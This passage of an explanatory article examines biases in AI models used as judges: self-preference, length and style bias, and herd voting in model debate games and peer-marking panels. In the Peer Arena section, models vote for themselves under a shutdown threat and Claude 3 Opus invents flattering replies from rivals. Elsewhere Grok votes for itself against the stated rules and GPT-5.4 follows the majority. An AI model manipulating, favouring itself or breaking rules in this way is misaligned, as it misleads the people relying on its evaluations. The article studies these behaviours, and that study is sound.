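Ansari and colleagues published their results before completing their physician review, so their study shows how far each judge departs from the other seven, but not which side is right. If Sol ranked its own answers higher because of a real strength that every other judge missed, its Answer Rank Bias would be the same as if it had favored them unfairly.

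Feng and colleagues had already used the 620 questions in a test with 149 physicians. The physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general models of the same age or older (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria and put GPT-5.5 last on each. The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers. They mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much too highly.

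Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the judges' rankings matched the physicians'. Tau is the share of contestant pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. Gemini's rankings averaged 0.47 across the five criteria and Claude's 0.27, but GPT-5.5's averaged −0.20, so it disagreed with the physicians on more pairs than it agreed. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

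These numbers are rough because four contestants make only six pairs, but they suggest that the average of several models is a poor substitute for doctors. They also make it more likely that Sol, a newer model from the same maker as GPT-5.5, overrates its answers. The physicians are an imperfect standard too, because they often disagreed with one another. OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey that it won, although outside researchers analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the survey.

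A partial ground truth already existed for the consultations. The cases that Liang and colleagues adapted come with checklists based on the original teaching materials, with items such as whether the doctor gives a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug in time. In their tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 60.4% of the items. Ansari and colleagues left out the checklists. They also left out the part of the simulation that supplies examination and test results, so their doctors could not have completed every item in four turns. Comparing the judgments with the achievable items would still have given some indication of which judges were right.

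*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared judges from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with physicians using the same scoring rubric. By contrast with Ansari and colleagues, it found no systematic self-preference on the four tasks where it checked, although the judges often disagreed with the physicians and with one another. The format may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a strict ranking, like the votes on the blog posts, can magnify a preference that barely changes a score. Even in Ansari and colleagues' data, the raw scores show no consistent pattern across judges. Four judges scored their own answers clearly higher than the outside judges did, two scored them about the same and two scored them lower.

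### Twice the length, a better place

The judges also strongly favored longer answers. Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question that were rated by the same judge, adjusting for the model that wrote them and their position in the list. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more out of 5. The difference in rank is large, given that only 0.7 places separated the third-placed model from the sixth. In the consultations, doubling the length went with a gain of 1.66 places after two turns and between 2.7 and 3.0 places for consultations with other numbers of turns.

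A general preference for long answers can't explain the self-preference results, because the model that wrote an answer and the outside judges rank the same text. Self-preference was smaller for a model's longer answers to the clinicians' questions but larger for its longer consultations. Ceiling effects may account for the smaller self-preference on long answers, since a model has less room to move its own answer up if every judge ranks it highly.

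Longer answers may contain more useful information, so the link between length and rank does not prove that the judges were wrong to prefer them. The physicians in the OpenEvidence survey also tended to rate the longer of two answers as more accurate and more complete. However, *The Unreliable Judges*, which compared six models with 71 human experts, found that the models still gave long answers high marks even when the researchers paired those answers with the wrong questions.

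## When style outweighs correctness

Ansari and colleagues' results can't show whether their judges rewarded length itself. To find out, a researcher has to change the style of an answer, keep its correctness the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

How to do this depends on the feature. To test length, the researcher pads an answer with words that add no facts. To test lists and headings, the researcher puts the same content into markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. To test citations, the researcher adds a reference that does not support the answer. Most judges can't open a reference, so they may give credit simply because it is there, especially if their instructions ask them to mark source quality. Confidence is harder to isolate. Changing "this drug may help" to "this drug will help" changes the claim as well as the tone, so it is safer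 to add phrases like "without question" to an answer that is already plainly right or plainly wrong. (Persuasive speech can also matter when models debate one another.)

A polished answer combines many such features. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, a GPT-4 judge gave high accuracy scores to some well-structured answers that contained important clinical errors, for example about how a disease is inherited. Lai and colleagues tested the effect of presentation directly by having a model rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench to fit a judge's suspected preferences, such as a preference for novel information, while keeping the answers wrong. The average error rate of seven small judges rose from 42.5% to 49.4%. This rise overstates the effect of a typical rewrite, because the researchers kept only the kinds of rewriting that had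 increased a judge's errors.

Judges have some reason to rely on style, because it is often a good guide to quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. In one set, the more informative answer was the right choice in 68% of pairs, so a judge could score 68% by always picking it and ignoring the image. The judges scored more than 65%. When the researchers changed the set so that the more informative answer was right in only half the pairs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

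### A wrong fact costs less than sarcasm

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4. They put one important factual error into each answer, for example by changing "always" to "never". They also told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the original answers in three styles without changing the factual claims: bland and repetitive, as short as possible, and sarcastic.

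With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judged model's score fell by 8% when its answers were bland, 13% when they contained an error, 63% when they were short and 96% when they were sarcastic. A score of 50 would therefore drop to 43.5 for answers containing an error and to 2 for sarcastic ones.

These changes differ in severity. One error leaves most of a long answer correct, while sarcasm spoils all of it, and the shortest version may have lost helpful explanation. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed many of the errors, which would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style. Either way, the result is equally bad for anyone who wants to measure correctness.

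Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the contestants, the overall score had an average Pearson correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. But the same judge gave both the overall and the style scores, and a judge that favors an answer for any reason may rate its style highly too. This weakens the evidence that style outweighs correctness.

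The comparison with ground truth is more convincing. The researchers combined 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction-following and safety, all with known answers. They then compared models before and after extra training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One model's score from the Arena-Hard judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points, so the higher Arena-Hard score may reflect some real improvement, but not in knowledge.

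### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 requests with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and it estimates the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model could change its score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

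Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. It fits this model to the judge's verdicts:

P(contestant wins) = logistic(*M* + *L* × tanh(*d*) + *Q*)

*M* is the contestant's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length in standard deviations, *L* is how strongly length affects the verdict, and *Q* adjusts for the particular request. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. After fitting the model, the researchers set *d* to zero and recalculate the win rate.

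Suppose *M* is −0.4, *L* is 0.8, *Q* is zero and the contestant's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21) ≈ 55%. Removing the length term lowers that chance to logistic(−0.4) ≈ 40%, so the contestant is no longer the favourite.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% for the concise version to 51.6% for the detailed one. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places. The correction was less complete for some other models, such as Claude 2.1, which scored 18.2% when concise and 30.3% when detailed, compared with 9.2% and 24.4% before.

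A length correction can also create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut short the answers a model would get wrong anyway, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps *L* from growing too large. But a length correction doesn't fix a judge's other weaknesses, and researchers have since topped automatic benchmarks by giving the same uninformative answer to every question.

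The method also assumes that length deserves no credit. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more of what the user needs, the correction may wrongly lower its score. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sensibly reports both adjusted and unadjusted scores for its open-ended medical questions.

### Are longer answers simply better?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues attribute an answer's success in a comparison partly to how much information it contains, which depends on length, and partly to qualities such as correctness and consistency, which do not. A judge that prefers the longer answer may therefore be responding to the information in it.

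*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) concludes that its six judges, which marked answers against a list of required points, rewarded the points an answer covered rather than its length. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230 characters, while another averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520. The conclusion is plausible, although this comparison can't rule out a length bonus that happened to make up for weaker content in the longer answers.

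Padding and truncation tests can show whether a judge prefers longer answers for their length or their content. Padding lengthens an answer without adding information, while truncation removes content. A judge that relies only on length will choose the longer answer in both tests, while one that relies on content will choose the complete answer over the truncated one but won't favor the padded one.

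*Judging the Judges* tested how five judges respond to padding and truncation. For the padding test, a model expanded short answers without adding facts, which produced 50 pairs. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The study measured the preference for markdown over plain prose the same way. For the truncation test, it cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length.

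| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one | Markdown score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 88% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 100% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.68 |

All five judges recognised a complete answer, but the Llama and Gemini judges also favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It slightly preferred the shorter answer, by a net 6 verdicts out of 50, but this could be chance. In 16 of the 50 padding-test pairs, however, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not padded.

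In the clinical study *The Unreliable Judges*, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues used a harsher test, pairing answers with unrelated questions. Long answers still kept their high scores. Completeness can't explain this, since a thorough answer to a different question doesn't help the person asking. Short answers did lose their high scores, so the judges were not ignoring the questions altogether. The researchers also altered the judges' internal calculations and concluded that wordiness was a major cause of the models' preference for AI-written answers.

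### A contradictory result

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including several from early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly favoured padding in the other study, it was 0.001.

These correlations are suspiciously low. Better answers are often longer, so even a fair judge should show some positive correlation. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02, so 21 results below 0.011 are closer to zero than expected even if length had no effect. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, and an error in combining the two results may have cancelled out the effect. The padding tests are better evidence because they change the length directly.

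Newer judges may be less susceptible to style. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of different strengths on four datasets and found that stronger ones had less length bias, but still had some.

### Which remedies worked

*Judging the Judges* also tested nine ways to make verdicts fairer. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict was the most reliable way to reduce the preference for markdown. The preference score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still left a substantial preference. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, reasoning first raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

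A combined method, which added a list of criteria and a second verdict with the answers in reverse order, worked best on ordinary MT-Bench questions. Agreement with human raters rose from 58% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, and on LLMBar it cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

No remedy consistently reduced the preference for padding. The combined method increased it in four of the five judges, moving Claude from −0.12 to 0.14 and GPT-4o from −0.04 to 0.28. So a judge can agree more with people and still favor padding more than before. Evaluators worried about formatting can convert all the answers to plain text before judging.

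### Do people have the same taste?

People also tend to prefer longer answers, but usually less strongly than models do. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six clinicians and five models rate answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. An answer one standard deviation longer had 1.20 times the odds of a higher rating, both from the clinicians and from GPT-5, which would turn an even chance into about 55%. The multiplier was 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would turn an even chance into 72% and 77%. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was the least affected at 1.11.

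The longer answers in this study were not padded versions of the shorter ones, so the models may have preferred them partly for their real content. That could explain why one Claude model strongly favoured longer answers here while another did not favour padding. But the ratings also suggest that judges are too tolerant of filler. Every model except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, but the ratings showed no such pattern for missing information.

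Evidence of human preferences on formatting is limited. In *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 of the markdown and prose pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. One of the two people was the study's author, and the two agreed on only about half the pairs. The judges preferred markdown most strongly for mathematics, facts and code, where headings and lists can make an answer easier to follow, and least strongly for creative writing.

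A preference that a model judge shares with people can become a problem once developers exploit it. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for its judge's length bias because people showed a similar bias in its data. According to Dubois and colleagues, developers then exploited the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

Human votes have needed a correction for style too. LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, uses a method called style control, which works much like AlpacaEval's correction. The regression that turns votes into a ranking includes the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so that the ranking can exclude their influence.

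The best-known case involving style and human votes came in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the Arena. Voters saw an experimental version tuned for conversation, whose answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The version Meta had released for download later ranked 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the difference in rank does not measure the effect of style alone. But the case shows that a developer can tune a model to please human voters as well as model judges, and that a high rank may belong to a model the public cannot use. LMArena's stated policy is to rank only publicly released models, though it still lets companies test unreleased ones privately and learn which tone voters prefer.

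## Models that debate one another and then vote

Persuasive writing may matter even more when contestants can address their judges directly. In Peer Arena, an online experiment published under the name Oddbit, the same models are both contestants and judges. Five of them talk with one another and then vote privately on which one should survive.

The prompt in Oddbit's *Game 8df236fb* tells the models that all but the winner will be shut down. Each model speaks five times, in the same order every round, and can write up to three short paragraphs at a time. It may vote for itself, but it needs at least one other vote to win. In some games the models see one another's names, and in others they see only the letters A to E. The project had run 298 games with 17 models by early 2026, when Limitless released the podcast episode *Testing AI Morality in Competitive Social Games*.

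The prompt doesn't give the models a problem to solve. In the game above, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) spent their turns describing how they might work together. gpt-oss-120b offered benchmarks showing that MiniMax-M2 could handle 80% of routine queries, and none of the others asked to see them. gpt-oss-120b won with three votes, from itself, GPT-5.1 and MiniMax-M2, while Claude and Grok voted for themselves. gpt-oss-120b had suggested using GPT-5.1 for advanced reasoning.

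### Votes for oneself

Oddbit publishes one rating that counts every vote and another that excludes models' votes for themselves. The table combines figures from Oddbit's pages on three of the models, *gpt-5.1*, *gpt-5.2* and *claude-haiku-4.5*. Both ratings are for games in which names were shown.

| Model | Voted for itself, names shown | Voted for itself, names hidden | Rating with self-votes | Rating without self-votes |
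|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% of 70 games | 94% of 33 games | 1691 | 1621 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% of 55 games | 86% of 29 games | 1687 | 1335 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% of 65 games | 38% of 26 games | 1439 | 1435 |

A model that voted at random would choose itself 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose itself in only 11% of its games, according to a news item by Mordi. That figure also seems to come from games in which names were shown, because Mordi gives Opus the same rating, 1699, that the hosts of Limitless read from the leaderboard for those games.

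All three models in the table voted for themselves more often when names were hidden, although only GPT-5.1's increase is too large to attribute to chance. So a model does not need to see its brand name to vote for itself. A simpler explanation is the prompt's threat of shutdown, since a model that takes it at face value should vote for itself however good the others are. A high rate of self-voting is therefore poor evidence of self-preference. Opus had the highest rating of all the models, so by the other voters' standards it probably voted for itself too rarely, which means that a low rate isn't evidence of good judgment either.

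Counting self-votes can change the ranking considerably. Without them, GPT-5.2 drops from third place to eighth in the games with names shown. With names hidden, GPT-5.1 leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1799 to 1611 if self-votes count, but trails it by 1398 to 1845 if they don't.

### The last word

No single speaking position was best for every model. GPT-5.1 won 53% of its games when it spoke first, and its win rate rose with each later position, to 57%, 63%, 67% and then 80% when it spoke last. Speaking last could plausibly be an advantage, because the last speaker can respond to everyone else in each round and makes the final statement before the vote. GPT-5.2 did best when it spoke first, winning 82% of those games and 67% when it spoke last. Claude Haiku 4.5 won 40% of its games when it spoke first and none when it spoke last.

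These percentages are also uncertain. GPT-5.1 won 51% of its games with names shown, less than its win rate in any of the five positions, so the position figures can't come from those games alone. Even if they cover all 103 of its games, each position would have only about 20, and chance could explain much of the rise. Speaking order may well matter, but the results for the three models together don't suggest that going last helps in general.

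Oddbit also counts the qualities that voters mentioned. They praised GPT-5.1 most often for reliability (29 times), followed by utility (20), honesty (13), ethics (10) and rigor (9). They praised Claude Haiku 4.5 most often for honesty (13 times) and only twice for reliability. Reliability is hard to observe in a conversation of 25 short turns. In one of its votes for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 praised the model's proposals for AI governance, such as rules that expire after a set time. In a few games the voters had better evidence. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 voted for GPT-5.2 partly because GPT-5.2 had noticed formatting errors that others overlooked.

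### Does winning take intelligence?

One of the podcast's hosts remarked that Peer Arena tests persuasion, not which model is smartest. Oddbit's *Game 59bf4648*, played with names hidden, supports him. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, won the votes of all four opponents: GPT-4o and the newer Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini gave the reasonable explanation that Claude had moved the discussion beyond generalities by proposing a concrete test case, a user who asks how to make a bomb.

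But Claude's third turn had also gone far beyond the length limit. After its own contribution, Claude invented a long series of replies from the other models, many of them full of praise for Claude. None of the other models objected. Qwen3-Max began its next turn by completing a sentence left unfinished in the invented text. Gemini criticised GPT-4o for an incomplete final turn that Claude had invented, although GPT-4o's real turns were complete. Gemini then broke the rules by announcing its vote twice during the discussion, and GPT-4o declared Claude the winner before the voting had started.

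A larger experiment suggests that success in such games is somewhat related to capability. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had 49 models play 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*. In each game, seven models with hidden names talk privately in pairs, make public speeches and vote one another out until two are left. The five eliminated models then choose the winner. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected by chance, while o4-mini, a small model from 2025, won none of its 30.

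Murphy gives each model a skill λ, estimated from its wins and the strength of its opponents. The chance that model *i* wins a game is

P(*i* wins) = λᵢ / (sum of λ for all players in the game)

GPT-5.5 ranks first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. In a contest between these two, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/(5.64 + 3.10) ≈ 65% of the time. The ranking only loosely matches other evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but it ranks fourteenth here, three places below the much older o3.

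The formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on which other models are playing, and Murphy's analysis of the final votes casts doubt on that. When the two finalists came from different makers, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own maker than models from other companies were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and 3.7 for Anthropic's, and only OpenAI's was statistically significant on its own. Judges of medical answers, who also saw no names, showed a similar family preference. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so votes from one another may have raised their ratings somewhat, though probably not enough to explain GPT-5.5's lead.

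### Following the majority

Models that talk before voting can also copy one another. AI Roundtable, a website run by the company Opper, has several models choose from a list of options, read one another's arguments and then vote again. Users make up the questions and each discussion normally takes place only once, so the transcripts are anecdotal, but they show how a majority can form.

In Opper's *Introduce yourselves then Debate amongst yourselves which of yourselves is the best*, Claude received four of the six votes, although Opper's automatic summary includes the line "All models agreed on A", the letter for Claude. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6 called its rivals' support "perhaps the most persuasive argument of all". DeepSeek V3.2 also cited the consensus to support its vote. Mistral Large 3 argued for Claude in the first person, referring to "my 200K-token context window" as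 if it were Claude. Grok 4.1 Fast complained of a "herd mentality" and voted for itself.

Models cited public rankings in Opper's *Which AI LLM model do you adore the most, apart from yourself?*. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that can search the web, voted for Claude and cited a leaderboard score of 1448 and 91.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Kimi K2.5 also voted for Claude and wrote that Sonar's benchmarks confirmed its original reasoning. The figures may be accurate, but both models used them to support their votes without having examined any of Claude's work. Grok voted for itself, although the question had ruled that out.

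The oddest change of vote is in Opper's *Let's start a game*, where the model with the most votes would be eliminated. GPT-5.4 first voted against Grok. But three other models had voted against GPT-5.4, so it reasoned that joining the largest group was safest and voted to eliminate itself in what became a unanimous final vote.

Copying removes the main benefit of asking several judges. Suppose five judges each pick the better of two contestants 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time. If four of them simply follow the fifth, the majority is right only 60% of the time, but the verdict is unanimous and looks far more convincing. Discussion can still help if one judge points out an error that the others can check. In these transcripts, the models had little to check except one another's claims about themselves. (Panels that mark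 written answers anonymously at least avoid this kind of campaigning.)

### A debate with a question and an outside jury

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also has models argue with one another, but about a specific question and before judges from other model families. The process has three stages.

1. A model acting as examiner writes questions in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing. It may later take part in the debates itself, but the prompt doesn't mention this.
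2. Two contestants debate each question in three rounds. In the first, A answers, B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A responds. They swap roles for the second round. In the third, each criticises the other's earlier answers and asks further questions.
3. Five judges read the whole debate and give individual verdicts. They then read one another's reasons, may change their minds, and decide by majority.

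The judges are the five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two contestants and any models from their families. Each pair of contestants debates 40 questions. To save time, each model debates only a few opponents of similar rank. The researchers started with nine models and later added six.

For the first nine models, the Spearman correlation between the resulting ranking and the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.867 when the judges saw only the contestants' initial answers and 0.917 when they saw the full debates. With all 15 models, it was 0.921. MT-Bench's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.829 for the nine models and 0.887 for all 15.

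The gain from the debates is smaller than it sounds. Spearman correlation can be calculated as

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and *n* is the number of models. With nine models, a correlation of 0.867 means that Σ*d*² is 16, and 0.917 means that it is 10. Swapping two neighbouring models in an otherwise correct ranking adds 2, so the debates improved the ranking by the equivalent of three such swaps. With so few models, this could easily be chance.

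### Why a debate might be informative

One example shows how questioning can reveal a lack of ability. The examiner asked how many different ways the letters of LETTER can be arranged. The word has six letters, with two Es and two Ts, so the answer is 6!/(2! × 2!) = 720/4 = 180. Yi-34B miscounted the repeated letters and got the factorials wrong. Claude 3 Haiku identified both problems and asked about BANANA, where the answer is 6!/(3! × 2!) = 60. Yi got the factorials wrong again, which gave the judges much stronger evidence than a single wrong answer that it didn't understand the method.

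In Peer Arena, a model can claim to be reliable without giving the others any way to check. Here, by contrast, an opponent has a reason to look for errors, and its follow-up questions are new, so a contestant can't rely on a memorised answer. For mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the judges also receive a reference answer from the best-performing judge. That answer may be wrong, but it means the judges don't have to rely only on the debaters' confidence. No judge can vote for itself or for a related model. The researchers also choose at random which contestant speaks first, give both the same number of actions and cut off any text over the length limit.

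It is less clear that the criticism improved the ranking. Judges who read the debates saw several answers from each contestant instead of one, and the extra answers alone should make a verdict more accurate. A fairer comparison would have given each contestant the same number of extra questions without contact. Contact can also hide differences between contestants. In a role-play task, Claude 3 Haiku began with a plain answer, then adopted the more suitable speaking style of its opponent, Command R+. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn from each other, but a judge who wants to know what Haiku can do alone should give it less credit for the later turns.

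Discussion does not necessarily make the judges more accurate either. Two randomly chosen judges agreed 53% of the time before the judges read one another's reasons and 64% of the time afterwards. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an improvement in quality, but judges would also agree more often if they merely followed the majority. The correlation with human votes rose from 0.883 to 0.917 when the judges discussed their verdicts, but this is equivalent to only two swaps of neighbouring models in the ranking.

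Human preference is also a limited measure of capability, since Arena voters and model judges may share the same tastes and both be wrong. The nine models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, which made them fairly easy to rank. Arena voters also judge replies to their own questions, without any cross-examination. If a debate exposed a weakness that didn't show in those replies, the judges would be right to disagree with the voters, but their disagreement would still lower the correlation.

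## Panels of models that mark one another's answers

Models can also judge one another without conversation. Each model answers a question alone and then marks the others' answers with the names hidden. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released a small program that does this, LLM Council, in November 2025. He wrote it over a weekend because he wanted to read a book with several models.

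Karpathy's LLM Council sends the user's question to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which answer separately. Each model then ranks the anonymous answers for accuracy and insight. Finally, a "chairman", Gemini 3 in Karpathy's setup, reads the answers and rankings and writes a single reply. Karpathy, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, says the models "review and rank each other's work". VirtusLab, a software company that reviewed the code, adds that each model also ranks its own answer. If three of the four models rank an answer third and its author ranks it first, the author's vote moves its average place from 3 to 2.5, the middle of the list.

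According to VentureBeat, the panel consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and put Claude last, but Karpathy found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. He was surprised by how often models preferred another model's answer to their own, but this is weak evidence about self-preference. If four answers, including the judge's own, are equally good, a judge with no self-preference will choose another model's answer 75% of the time.

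One reader's impressions of one book can't settle whether he or the panel was right. The panel ranked accuracy and insight, while he complained about length, so both may have been right. Still, the disagreement fits the preference for long answers that many model judges have shown in controlled tests. To find out whether peer marks reflect capability, researchers need questions with known answers.

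### Twelve models write their own exam

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), first released as PeerRank, reports the most direct test, with 12 models from nine companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 35 questions on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. All 12 then answered all 420 questions, using at most 200 words per answer and the same web search results for current events.

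Every model marked every answer from 1 to 10. The prompt told the judges to put correctness before eloquence and not to guess which model had written each answer. A model's peer score is the average mark it receives from the other 11. The peer scores use 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 marks.

The models marked the answers three times. In the main condition, the answers came in random order without names. In the second, the order was random but the names were visible, and in the third, the names were hidden but the order was always the same. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In the fixed order, the model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than in the random order. Only one model held that position, so the gain may not apply to the others.

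Models gained little from writing the questions themselves. On average, a model's answers to its own questions scored only 0.04 points higher than its answers to the other questions. Gemini 3 Pro did 0.41 points better on its own questions, but Grok 4.1 Fast did 0.47 points worse. The bigger problem was a lack of variety. Six models wrote the familiar puzzle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five asked for the capital of Australia. Removing repeats and paraphrases reduced the 420 questions to 346 distinct tasks.

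### Peer marks and correct answers

The models' questions had no answer key, so Margalit and colleagues repeated the blind marking with two existing tests. They used 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and 611 mathematics word problems from GSM8K. Across the 12 models, the Pearson correlation between peer score and accuracy was 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. The Spearman correlations were 0.881 and 0.763. The marks that models gave themselves correlated less closely with accuracy, with a Pearson correlation of 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

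These figures are good evidence that peer marks contain information, but 12 models are too few to measure how much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.97 for the peer scores on TruthfulQA and from −0.05 to 0.85 for the self-scores.

Self-preference is only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the judges differed in severity. On the 420 questions, models with higher peer scores tended to be stricter (a correlation of −0.685 between generosity and peer score). Stricter self-marking by the stronger models would weaken the link between self-scores and accuracy even if no model favoured itself. Peer scores largely avoid this problem because almost the same group of judges marks every model.

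The judges agreed only moderately about which answers were good. The correlation between two judges' marks averaged 0.609 and varied considerably from pair to pair. Agreement on the marks themselves can be much lower. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), four openly available models rated the same answers, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike a correlation, alpha also falls when two judges put the answers in the same order but one marks more strictly.

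One of the researchers also marked some of the answers to the models' own questions, and across 540 answers these marks had a correlation of 0.520 with the panel's average. That figure is for single answers, while 0.904 is for models' averages over hundreds of questions, so the two are not directly comparable. About 90% of the answers were also at least mostly correct, which left little variation to detect. But evaluators most need a panel for open questions without an answer key, and the only human check on those came from one person who worked on the study.

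### Three tiers of models

TruthfulQA and GSM8K both date from 2021. The judges may have seen many of the questions and answers in training, which would make them easier to mark than new material. Most of the 12 models also scored near the top on GSM8K. The Pearson correlation there is noticeably higher than the Spearman, so one or two weaker models may account for much of the Pearson figure.

Even without these problems, a high correlation can hide a judge's failure on the comparisons that people care about. Suppose six models form three tiers, with two similar models in each, and a judge gets the order wrong within every tier:

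| Model | Accuracy | Judge's mark | True place | Judge's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 8.8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 88% | 9.2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 62% | 5.8 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 58% | 6.2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 32% | 2.8 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 28% | 3.2 | 6 | 5 |

Every model is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × 6 / [6 × (36 − 1)] = 1 − 36/210 ≈ 0.83

The Pearson correlation is even higher, at about 0.99. The judge can clearly tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is less reliable than a coin toss for choosing between A and B. Choices between close models like these are more common, because buyers seldom need help to see that A is better than F.

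Nothing suggests that the panel in *Agents-as-Peers* reversed close pairs like this, but a correlation across models of very different ability can't rule it out. The study does not report how often the panel ranked two similar models correctly.

The models' exact places also depended on how the researchers combined the marks. They also tried Elo, a chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. A model "won" whenever a judge gave its answer a higher mark than another model's. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.755 with the ranking by average mark. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on in a list of 12 would still leave a correlation of 0.96, so some models must have moved several places. Part of this difference may come from the Elo calculation, because its result depends on the order in which the wins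 are entered. Adjusting for each judge's severity changed the ranking much less. The top five stayed in the same order, and no model moved more than two places.

### Sixty-six models in one ranking

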